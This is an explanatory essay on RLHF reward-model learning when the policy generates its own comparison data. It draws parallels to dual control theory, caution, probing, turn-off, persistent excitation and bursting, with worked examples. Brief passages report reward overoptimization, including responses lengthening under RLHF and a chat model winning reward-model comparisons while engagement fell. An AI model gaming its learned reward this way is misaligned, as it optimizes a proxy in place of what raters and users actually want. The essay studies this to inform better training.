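# Learning a reward model while the policy being optimized generates its data

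## How does a policy come to shape the data that trains its reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well under the reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that RLHF had become the central method for fine-tuning leading language models.

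Developers using RLHF collect comparisons, fit a reward model, and optimize the policy. In practice, they repeat these steps or run them at the same time, as Casper and colleagues note, although most descriptions present them as a single sequence. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats RLHF in production as an ongoing process. The improved policy then writes the answers for the next batch of comparisons, so its training determines which answers people judge. Control theorists have studied a similar problem since 1960 under the name dual control, in which a controller's actions both regulate an unfamiliar system and determine what the controller learns about it.

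### From comparisons to a reward

Here, a language model is a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution $\pi(y|x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. RLHF usually starts from a model already trained on example answers that people wrote, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This fixed starting model is the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

Developers sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a rater which is better. They could ask for a grade instead, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

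Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It supposes that each response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. An option whose reward is one unit higher is chosen about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is three units higher about 95% of the time. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way.

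The *reward model* $r_\theta$ is typically a copy of the language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Engineers choose its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the response that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost, they maximize

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in D} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

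This formula depends only on differences in reward. As Li and Yan (2025) point out in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. The sum runs only over the pairs in the dataset $D$, so when the reward model scores a response unlike any that raters saw, the score is an extrapolation.

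### From a reward to a policy

The next step trains the policy to earn a high score without straying too far from where it began:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the policy more often produces responses that the reference rarely produces. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty: it keeps some randomness in the output, helps keep the text coherent, and holds the policy near the region where the reward model is valid.

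This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The objective for one prompt equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so the objective is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens exactly when $\pi = \pi_r$.

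So the ideal policy is the reference policy, reweighted. A response that leads another by a reward gap $\Delta$ has its odds against that other multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, which makes $\beta$ extremely consequential. Li and Yan cite values of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. At $\beta = 0.01$ a lead of just 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. (Teams rescale their rewards differently, so one team's $\beta$ is not directly comparable with another's.)

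Real training only approaches this solution. $Z(x)$ sums over every possible text and can't be computed, so engineers move the policy toward the optimum with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), and often stop early. When Ziegler and colleagues tested against a reward they knew exactly, their policies were still well short of the optimum after two million training episodes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) methods instead use the formula to express the reward through the policy and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The reward is then implicit, but its accuracy still depends on which responses people compared.

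### Offline, iterated and online collection

RLHF methods differ in which policy writes the responses that raters see. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. In *offline* RLHF, the reference policy writes every response, and the reward model is fitted once. In *iterated* RLHF, which the paper calls periodic, the current policy writes 400 batches of 64 response pairs. The team then fits a new reward model to all the data collected so far, trains a new policy from the original starting point, and uses that policy to write the next 400 batches. In *online* RLHF, the reward model and the policy both get a small update after every batch.

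Other work uses "online" and "iterative" inconsistently. Some researchers call weekly retraining "online", while *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) reserves "iterative" for updates on large batches, to distinguish them from updates after each individual pair.

Iterated and online RLHF share the same loop. In round $t$:

1. Sample prompts, and for each prompt sample two responses from the current policy $\pi_t$.
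2. Ask raters which response they prefer, and add their choices to the dataset.
3. Fit the reward model $r_t$ to the whole dataset.
4. Train the next policy $\pi_{t+1}$ against $r_t$ with the KL penalty, and return to step 1.

The policy shapes the data in step 1. None of the four steps selects responses based on how much the reward model would learn from comparing them. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) observes that standard practice relies on the policy's randomness to produce informative comparisons.

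People train reward models on the current policy's outputs because a reward model trained only on old outputs is inaccurate on new ones. Optimization moves the policy's outputs away from the reward model's training data. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) notes that responses get longer and longer under RLHF. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier training run in which the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one averaged more than $e^{25}$. The starting model's responses also mostly deserve low rewards, so the reward model has little data on the high-reward responses that training pushes the policy to produce (*RLHF Deciphered*, 2024). If training continues anyway, the learned reward can keep rising while the true reward stalls or falls, which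 is called overoptimization.

Fresh comparisons address this directly but require more labels and engineering. They cover only responses that the current policy produces, so the reward model's errors about responses the policy has stopped giving can persist for many rounds.

### History: 2017 to 2023

This loop has been part of modern RLHF from the start. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. The agent acted, people compared clips of its behavior, and a reward model learned from the comparisons, all at the same time. When the team instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the method worked badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played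 endless identical volleys. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips. The team concluded that people have to provide feedback throughout training.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their online runs refitted the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. Offline collection did just as well for continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style. For summarizing Reddit posts, however, raters preferred the online-trained model's summary to the offline-trained model's on 64% of posts, according to the paper's results table (the introduction gives 71%). The team found the fully online system difficult to run because a bug in any part stopped everything, and drops in labeling quality often went unnoticed until training had finished. They recommended collecting data in large batches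 instead, and the field largely adopted this approach.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic refreshed their reward models and policies roughly every week. In their most useful test, they trained two policies using about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's data came only from early models. The second policy's data was split evenly between early models, models that picked their best-scoring sample, and models from the weekly loop. Raters clearly preferred the second policy, so the benefit did not come merely from having more data. Because the second policy's data was a mixture, the test does not isolate the weekly loop's contribution. The team also worried that RLHF makes a policy's output less varied, which would narrow the data it collects. To partly address this, they deployed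 several snapshots of the policy at once.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's engineers collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. They warned that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without data from the latest model, so they gathered new comparisons before each round of tuning. To keep the pairs diverse, they drew the two responses from different model variants and varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is.

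### A production loop reported in 2026

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of such a loop. It describes 15 successive versions of a chat model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team at Meta optimized for engagement rather than helpfulness, but followed the usual process. They deployed a version, filtered its conversations, paid annotators to compare responses, retrained the reward models on the enlarged dataset, and trained the next version.

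Their accuracy figures show how quickly a reward model becomes outdated. The reward model trained on data up to September 23, 2024 predicted annotators' choices 72.5% of the time on the September batch, but only 56% to 58% of the time on the October, November and December batches, where guessing gives 50%. Retraining restored accuracy each time. The December reward model scored 74.2% on the December batch and did no worse than the September model on the September batch. On a harder set, in which annotators chatted with the model live, the September reward model's accuracy fell from 61% to roughly chance.

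The changing policy may not account for all of that decline. User traffic, product features and some of the annotators' questions changed over the same months, and the pairs included rewritten responses and responses from a pool of models. The figures show that the reward model needed fresh data, but not how much of that need was due to the policy.

The same team documented that a policy also shapes its training data through the prompts. In a chat, the prompt contains the conversation so far, half of which the deployed model wrote. Starting from one checkpoint, the team trained one model on prompts from the latest version's traffic and another on prompts from older versions' traffic. In a live test, the first model produced 10.6% more engagement among people who used it at all. Fresh data did not make the loop safe. Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic as judged by the reward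 model, but engagement among people who used it fell by 2.9%.

### An example with three responses

To calculate this dependence in a small example, suppose one prompt has three possible responses. One is plain, one is padded (the same content at greater length), and one is unusual and better than both. The reference policy rarely produces the unusual one.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Ideal policy, β = 1 | Ideal policy, β = 0.1 |
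|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 1 | 63% | 0.05% |
| Padded | 0.35 | 0.5 | 22% | under 0.001% |
| Unusual | 0.05 | 2 | 14% | 99.9% |

The last two columns come from the exact solution above, with the true reward in place of a learned one. At $\beta = 1$ the weights are $0.60\,e^{1} = 1.63$, $0.35\,e^{0.5} = 0.58$ and $0.05\,e^{2} = 0.37$. They sum to 2.58, so the unusual response has probability $0.37/2.58$, or about 14%. The best response remains the least common because the penalty keeps the policy close to a reference that rarely produces it. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponents are ten times larger, and the unusual response gets almost all the probability.

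Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would choose the unusual response over the plain one 73% of the time and over the padded one 82% of the time. How often they see either comparison depends on which policy generates the pairs. If the reference policy samples both responses independently, 9.5% of pairs contain the unusual response and a different one. Under the ideal policy for $\beta = 1$, that rises to about 25%. Under the ideal policy for $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to about 0.1%, because nearly every pair contains the unusual response twice, and a choice between identical texts provides no information about reward. A policy optimized at $\beta = 0.1$ against a badly wrong reward could be just as concentrated on the wrong response.

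## What does dual control theory say about acting and learning at once?

Control engineers face a similar conflict between good performance and informative data. A controller should make small adjustments to hold a machine steady, and large ones to learn how it responds. In the lecture *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, Ritschel (2025) calls this conflict the fundamental paradox of adaptive control.

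### Feldbaum's problem

A. A. Feldbaum, a control theorist in Moscow, posed the problem formally in *Dual control theory. I* (1960), which introduced the idea of dual control and the question of how to design the statistically best controller of this kind. *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derived a general algorithm for it. *Theory of dual control* (1961) worked through two cases: holding a linear system steady, and searching automatically for the lowest point of a parabola. *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964) described dual control as combining "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with actions that bring the system to the required state.

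An ordinary controller tracks the physical state of a system, such as a temperature or a position. Feldbaum's controller also tracks what it knows about the system's unknown parameters, in the form of a probability distribution. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, calls this combined description the *hyperstate*. If $\xi_t$ is the hyperstate at time $t$, $u$ the controller's input and $c_{t+1}$ the cost at the next step, the best controller satisfies the Bellman equation:

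$$V_t(\xi) = \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,c_{t+1} + V_{t+1}(\xi_{t+1}) \,\big|\, \xi_t = \xi,\; u\,\big].$$

Here $V_t(\xi)$ is the lowest expected cost from time $t$ onward. The input affects both terms because it changes the immediate cost and the next hyperstate, including how much the controller will know. The equation contains no separate reward for learning, so the value of information is exactly the reduction in later cost that it produces.

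Åström says that this equation can be solved numerically only in very simple cases. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the combined system is nonlinear even when the physical system is linear, because the rule for updating beliefs is nonlinear. They also note that machine learning researchers study the same problem under the name Bayesian reinforcement learning. Despite faster computers, Mendez, Schena and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification*, still describe exact dual control as tractable only for relatively small problems.

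### Three controllers for one unknown number

Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, solved one of these small problems:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + b\,u_t + e_{t+1}.$$

Control theorists write $y$ for the measured output, not for a response as in the RLHF formulas. Suppose $y$ is the water level in a tank relative to a target, and $u$ is how far an operator turns an unmarked valve. The constant $b$ is the effect of one turn, and $e$ is random noise with variance $v$. The operator tries to keep the sum of $y^2$ small.

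An operator who knew $b$ would choose $u = -y/b$, which cancels the whole error and leaves only noise. An operator who doesn't know even the sign of $b$ has to learn about it, because no fixed rule of the form $u = -ky$ is safe. Under such a rule, the level follows $y_{t+1} = (1 - bk)\,y_t + e_{t+1}$, so if $b$ and $k$ have opposite signs, the rule amplifies the error at every step.

Let its belief about $b$ be a normal distribution with mean $\hat b$ and variance $P$. After each step it compares the actual change in level with the change it predicted:

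$$\hat b_{t+1} = \hat b_t + \frac{u_t P_t}{v + u_t^2 P_t}\,\big(y_{t+1} - y_t - \hat b_t u_t\big), \qquad \frac{1}{P_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{P_t} + \frac{u_t^2}{v}.$$

In the second formula, each step adds $u^2/v$ to the precision $1/P$, so the input controls learning. Doubling the input quadruples the information gained, and an input of zero gives none.

Now consider the next step alone. The expected squared error is

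$$\mathbb{E}\big[y_{t+1}^2\big] = (y + \hat b u)^2 + u^2 P + v.$$

*Certainty equivalence* treats $\hat b$ as the truth, which amounts to dropping the $u^2P$ term. The best input is then

$$u = -\frac{y}{\hat b}.$$

*Cautious control* keeps the $u^2P$ term. Setting the derivative $2\hat b(y + \hat b u) + 2uP$ to zero gives

$$u = -\frac{\hat b\, y}{\hat b^2 + P}.$$

The extra $P$ in the denominator makes the input smaller when the estimate is poor. As $P$ approaches zero, the two rules become the same.

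For example, let $y = 2$, $\hat b = 0.5$ and $P = v = 1$.

| Controller | Input | Expected squared error at the next step | Variance of $b$ afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −4 | 17 | 0.06 |
| Cautious | −0.8 | 4.2 | 0.61 |
| Leave the valve alone | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Trusting the estimate is more than three times as bad as doing nothing, because $b$ could easily be near zero or negative. But the oversized input also reveals $b$ almost exactly, even though the certainty-equivalent controller does not choose the input for that purpose.

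*Dual control* minimizes the cost over all the remaining steps with the full Bellman equation. This balances the damage an input may do against the value of the information it provides, so the controller may *probe*, using a larger input than the next step alone would justify. There is no simple formula for the input when more than one step remains.

### Turn-off

Caution can prevent learning, because uncertainty about $b$ keeps the input small and a small input reveals little about $b$. If the estimate in the example is changed to $\hat b = 0.1$, the cautious input is only about −0.2, which reduces the variance from 1 to 0.96. If the true $b$ is 1, the right input is −2, which would have reduced the variance to 0.2.

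At $\hat b = 0$ the cautious input is zero. Neither $\hat b$ nor $P$ changes afterward, so the controller never acts again, however far the level drifts. Control theorists call this *turn-off*, and *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (Wittenmark, 1971) is an early report on it.

If $b$ is constant and its estimate is nonzero, a controller that has stopped learning can recover. The cautious input is proportional to $y$, so it grows as noise pushes the tank level away from the target, and learning resumes, though the error is large in the meantime. The problem is worse when $b$ changes, because uncertainty then rises whenever the controller is not learning and shrinks its input further. Ritschel therefore recommends cautious control for constant or nearly constant parameters, but not for time-varying systems in general.

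### What a probe is worth

When only one step remains, the cautious rule is optimal, because there is no later decision that information from this step could improve. Klenske and Hennig note that probing appears only when the horizon is at least two steps. A two-step version of the tank is small enough to calculate.

Take $\hat b = 0$, $P = v = 1$ and $y = 2$, so that the cautious controller has turned off. On the last step the cautious rule is optimal, and substituting it into the expected squared error gives $v + Py^2/(\hat b^2 + P)$. Averaging this over everything the first step might reveal gives the total expected cost of a first input $u$:

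$$C(u) = \underbrace{y^2 + u^2 + 1}_{\text{first step}} \;+\; \underbrace{1 + \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\frac{y^2 + (1+u^2)\,z^2}{1 + u^2 z^2}\right]}_{\text{second step}}, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

| First input | Cost of first step | Cost of second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cautious) | 5.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| ±0.8 (about the best) | 5.6 | 4.6 | 10.2 |
| ±2 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |

The best probe adds 0.6 to the cost of the first step and reduces the cost of the second by 1.4. Probing in either direction works equally well because the controller has no information about which way the valve turns. An input of 2 reveals more, but the information doesn't lower the second step's cost enough to make up for the higher cost of the first. Klenske and Hennig plotted the expected cost for a similar two-step problem and also found minima on both sides of zero.

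Åström and Helmersson solved the problem for longer horizons. The hyperstate consists of $y$, $\hat b$ and $P$, which rescaling reduces to two ratios, $y/\sqrt{v}$ and $\hat b/\sqrt{P}$. Åström (2018), in lecture slides also titled *Adaptive Control*, shows the solution on a grid of 128 by 128 points for horizons of up to 30 steps. The control law is discontinuous, so a small change in the hyperstate can switch the best input from mild action to a strong probe. According to Åström's 1987 paper, dual control nearly matches cautious control when the error is large. When the error is moderate and the estimate is poor, it uses larger inputs than either of the simpler rules. All three controllers agree when the estimate is accurate.

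The grid does not scale to systems with many unknown parameters. A normal belief about six unknown parameters is described by six means and 21 variances and covariances. A grid with 128 points for each of those 27 numbers would have about $10^{57}$ points.

### Bar-Shalom and Tse's simulations

For larger problems, engineers need approximations. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, tested one that divides the expected cost of an input into three parts:

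$$J = J_{\text{deterministic}} + J_{\text{caution}} + J_{\text{probing}}.$$

The deterministic part is the cost if every estimate were correct. The caution part is the cost of uncertainty that the current input cannot remove but can make more or less harmful. The probing part is the cost of the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions, and an informative input reduces it. To evaluate a candidate input, the algorithm predicts the resulting path, approximates the costs of departing from it, and adds the three parts. It then searches for the input with the lowest total.

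Their test system resembles the tank, with a known constant push added and a charge for using large inputs. It runs for two periods, and only the effect of the input is unknown. Bar-Shalom and Tse compared their algorithm with certainty equivalence, a cautious controller and adaptive methods by MacRae and by Chow. For each first input they averaged the cost over 10,000 simulated runs, drawing the true gain afresh from the prior each time. They also searched for the best possible first input. The results for three of their seven settings were:

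| Method | Case I: input | Cost | Case IV: input | Cost | Case VII: input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 2.53 | 18.158 | 0 | 24.10 | 0.34 | 0.656 |
| Cautious | 1.71 | 17.239 | 0 | 24.10 | 0.49 | 0.633 |
| MacRae | 1.74 | 17.246 | 0 | 24.10 | −0.10 | 0.680 |
| Chow | 2.00 | 17.396 | 0 | 24.10 | 0.32 | 0.659 |
| Dual approximation | 1.33 | 17.350 | 2.40 | 18.70 | 0.08 | 0.681 |
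| Optimum | 1.63 | 17.230 | 1.67 | 17.60 | 0.85 | 0.605 |

In Case IV the prior mean of the gain is zero, as in the turn-off example. Four methods set the input to zero, learn nothing, and have a control cost of 24.10. The dual approximation probes and has a cost of 18.70. Its input is larger than the best one, but it still achieves 83% of the possible reduction in cost.

In Case I, where the estimated gain starts at −0.5, the dual approximation helps much less. It beats certainty equivalence but loses to the cautious controller, which comes within 0.01 of the optimum. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute the cautious controller's good results partly to *accidental learning*. Its first input is meant to regulate the system, but because that input isn't zero, the result also reveals something about the gain. In Case IV, an input of zero provides no such information, so learning requires a deliberate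 probe.

Case VII shows that approximations can perform poorly. The cost function assigns no cost to the state after the first period, so probing adds little to the total, and the optimal input is larger than that of any method tested. The dual approximation hardly probes and has the highest cost in the table.

Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that no algorithm was best overall, and they called for tests over longer horizons, since two periods leave little time to use what is learned. Cervin (1998), in *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, later trained an approximate dual controller for an integrator whose gain changes over time. The controller performed much better than certainty equivalence and cautious control. Deliberate probing seems to matter most when normal operation reveals little, or when old knowledge goes out of date.

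### When certainty equivalence is enough

Two years before these simulations, the same pair had studied when a controller can safely ignore probing. An input has a *dual effect* if it changes both the state and how uncertain the controller will be. For linear systems with quadratic costs, they proved in 1974 that certainty equivalence is optimal exactly when the input has no dual effect on the error covariance. Corva (2026) reviews this result in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*.

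Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in half of the proof. The absence of a dual effect does guarantee that certainty equivalence is optimal, but they constructed systems in which certainty equivalence is optimal even though the input affects the uncertainty. A dual effect therefore makes probing possible but doesn't guarantee that probing improves control.

Corva gives an example of the difference. With a sensor of constant accuracy, staying put and moving two units provide equally good information about a hidden position. If the sensor's noise variance is instead $1 + x^2$ at position $x$, staying at zero provides 0.55 nats of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and moving provides 0.17. The tank with an unknown valve also has a dual effect, because $u$ appears in the formula for the next variance.

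### Simpler ways to probe

Because optimal dual control is intractable, many practical designs start from the cautious controller and add some probing, as Wittenmark (2002) explains in *Adaptive dual control*. Ritschel lists several ways to do so. Engineers can set a minimum size for the input, limit how uncertain the estimate may become, add a test signal, or include a term for uncertainty in the objective. For the tank, one version of the last method gives

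$$u = -\frac{\hat b\, y}{\hat b^2 - \rho P}.$$

Setting $\rho = 0$ gives certainty equivalence, and $\rho = -1$ gives cautious control. Small positive values make the controller act more strongly when it is uncertain. (The formula breaks down as $\rho P$ approaches $\hat b^2$, and it still gives zero when $\hat b = 0$, so it does not cure complete turn-off.)

Another line of work guarantees worst-case performance instead of optimizing average performance, which sometimes allows an exact solution. In the slides *Dual Control*, Rantzer considers an unstable system in which the input's effect is either +1 or −1. For a loose guarantee, certainty equivalence is optimal, with an input 0.63 times the current error. For a tighter guarantee, the optimal controller roughly doubles the input, to 1.3 times the error, until the data clearly indicate one sign. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer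 (2026) extends the explicit solution to a broader class of single-input systems in which only the input's effect is unknown. The controller randomizes its input while data are scarce and switches to certainty equivalence once it has enough.

### The same problem in RLHF

Each element of the control problem has a counterpart in the RLHF loop.

| Dual control | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Unknown effect $b$ | The raters' true reward $r^*$ |
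| Input $u$ | The pair of responses sampled for a prompt |
| Measured output | The rater's choice |
| Estimate $\hat b$ | The reward model |
| Variance $P$ | Uncertainty about the reward, which an ordinary reward model does not track |
| Zero input | A pair of identical responses |
| Certainty equivalence | Training the policy as if the latest reward model were correct |
| Caution | Lowering the scores of responses whose reward is uncertain |
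| Probing | Sampling pairs because their comparison would be informative |

In these terms, the standard loop uses certainty equivalence, and any learning is accidental in Bar-Shalom and Tse's sense. The loop also has a dual effect, because the choice of pairs determines where the reward model becomes accurate. The classical theorem therefore does not guarantee that certainty equivalence is optimal here.

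RLHF researchers have arrived at some of the same remedies. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a family of methods that add an exploration bonus to the training objective, much as control engineers add a term for uncertainty. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) motivates exploration by the fact that, at any point in training, some comparisons would improve the model's responses dramatically while others would barely change them.

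The correspondence is weakest on the physical state. The water level at one step is the starting point for the next, but RLHF prompts usually arrive independently from a fixed distribution, whatever the policy did before. Theorists call this a *contextual dueling bandit*: a learner sees a context, offers two options, and observes which one wins. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) treats it as the special case of sequential decision-making in which each episode lasts one step. Only the belief $B_t$ about the reward carries over between rounds. If the payoff is the average true reward of the two sampled responses, and the KL penalty is left out, the Bellman equation becomes

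$$V_t(B_t) = \max_{\pi^{(1)},\,\pi^{(2)}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(r^*(x,y_1) + r^*(x,y_2)\big) + V_{t+1}(B_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, B_t\Big],$$

where $\pi^{(1)}$ and $\pi^{(2)}$ are the policies that write the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$.

Exploration is safer when no physical state carries over from one action to the next. A bad probe can leave a chemical plant in a dangerous condition, but a bad response to one prompt does not affect the next prompt. Klenske and Hennig observe that comparatively simple exploration methods, which don't need to calculate how each action will change future beliefs, can work well when a problem restarts repeatedly with the same dynamics.

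An operator who has stopped learning about the valve can still see the water level drifting, and the growing error eventually forces larger inputs. When an RLHF policy never produces the best response, there is no such warning, because the raters' choices don't show that a better response was missing.

Prompts are not always independent of the policy. In a chat product like the one Nie and colleagues describe, the policy partly determines its later prompts. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) also discusses work in which the learner selects the prompts as well as the responses.

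Probing can also be less disruptive in RLHF than in the tank. Each input to the tank both regulates and tests it, so every probe disturbs the system. RLHF developers can pay raters to compare unusual responses that no user will ever receive. If only the final policy matters, the main cost of such a probe is paying for the label. Much of the theory instead uses regret, which counts the quality of the responses sampled in every round, so acting and learning conflict again. Regret is the appropriate measure when the comparisons come from live conversations.

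The belief is also far harder to represent. In the tank, two numbers describe everything the controller knows about $b$, but a reward model may have billions of parameters, and no simple formula updates a probability distribution over them. A larger $u$ always reveals more about $b$, but a pair of responses has no comparable magnitude to increase. What a comparison reveals depends on which two responses it contains, and parameters that no comparison gives information about remain unknown however many labels developers buy. Control theorists address this problem with the condition of persistent excitation.

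## When do comparisons carry enough information to determine the reward?

*Persistent excitation* is the condition that the data keep varying in every direction needed to determine the unknown parameters. Control engineers developed it for systems with numerical measurements. The same mathematics applies to people's choices between responses, with one extra factor.

### The condition for least squares

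Suppose each measurement is a weighted sum of known inputs plus noise:

$$y_{t+1} = \theta\cdot h_t + e_{t+1}.$$

The vector $h_t$ holds the inputs at time $t$, and $\theta$ holds the unknown weights. The inputs are persistently exciting if there are a window length $m$ and a constant $\alpha > 0$ such that, for every starting time $t$,

$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+m-1} h_k h_k^{\top} \succeq \alpha I.$$

The outer product $hh^{\top}$ is the matrix of all products of two entries of $h$. The inequality means that for every unit vector $v$, the sum of $(v\cdot h_k)^2$ over the window is at least $\alpha$. Each measurement gives information along only one direction, so a window must contain at least as many inputs as unknown weights, and those inputs must point in different directions.

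In least squares, the outer products also measure how much the data reveal about the weights. Cai and Ydstie show in *Dual Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Disturbances* that each measurement adds $hh^{\top}$ to the inverse of the covariance matrix $P$, taking the noise variance as one. This is the matrix version of the tank's precision formula. Under persistent excitation, precision grows in every direction and the estimates converge to the true weights. Without it, some combination of weights can stay as uncertain as it was at the start.

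### How feedback removes the variation

An engineer testing a machine on a bench can choose inputs that vary in every direction, but once the estimator is part of a control loop, the controller makes that choice. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, calls this loss of control over the inputs the fundamental obstacle that separates adaptive control from ordinary system identification. Cai and Ydstie add that holding a process at a fixed setting, the most common task in control engineering, usually provides too little excitation, meaning that the inputs vary too little for estimation.

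The tank shows why. Suppose the level also changes by itself, so that there are two unknowns:

$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + b\,u_t + e_{t+1}.$$

Let the true values be $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, as in the system that Cai and Ydstie simulate. The rule $u = -0.5y$ then cancels the whole error at each step. But under that rule every input $h = (y, -0.5y)$ lies on a single line, so the data determine only $a - 0.5b$. An operator who believes that $a = 3$ and $b = 6$ predicts every future level as well as one who knows the true values, however long they both watch. Good regulation also keeps $y$ close to zero, so even the information about $a - 0.5b$ accumulates slowly.

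The mistaken operator would choose the same rule, so the mistake does no harm while the target stays at zero. If the target moves to 1, the correct valve turn from level zero is 1/2, but the mistaken operator turns it by 1/6 and the level rises to only 1/3.

### Bursting

Such hidden errors can also grow. Brian Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed that several widely used estimation algorithms can produce bursting, which means sudden large swings that later die down. Espana and Praly (1993) report that Anderson attributed bursting to reference signals, the targets that the controller follows, that were not persistently exciting. The suggested remedy was to use inputs that contain many frequencies. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) counted bursting among the reasons that practitioners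 were right to distrust adaptive control.

Hovd and Bitmead describe the cycle in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*. The estimates first settle among values that fit the data. Noise then moves them among these values, and no prediction error pushes them back because all the values fit. The output looks good during this drift. Eventually the estimates approach values at which the input would have almost no control over the output, and the controller responds with violent inputs. Those inputs produce informative data, the estimates return to reasonable values, and the drift starts again.

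In the tank, every pair of estimates with $a = 0.5b$ fits the data, including pairs close to zero. Suppose noise has moved the estimates to $\hat a = 0.05$ and $\hat b = 0.01$. Under the rule $u = -0.5y$, they predict a next level of $0.045y$ when the truth is zero, an error that is hard to detect in the noise. But a certainty-equivalent operator recalculates the rule from the estimates and gets $u = -5y$. The real level then follows $y_{t+1} = -9y_t$, plus noise, so its distance from zero grows ninefold at every step.

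Estimates can drift for a long time without visible damage. In one of Hovd and Bitmead's simulations, a controller estimated five parameters while following a target made of two sine waves, which can determine only four. The estimates wandered over a run of about two million samples, but the controller kept following its target well.

Tsakalis proved that a broad class of estimators has this weakness. For any wrong value $\theta_0$, if the inputs are weak enough, $\theta_0$ and the true $\theta$ predict almost the same outputs, and a disturbance equal to the difference makes the data fit $\theta_0$ perfectly. An estimator that converges when given good data will therefore converge to $\theta_0$. A strong input in the direction of $\theta_0 - \theta$ then produces a prediction error roughly equal to the size of the input times the distance between $\theta_0$ and $\theta$. A smaller disturbance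 does not improve this worst case.

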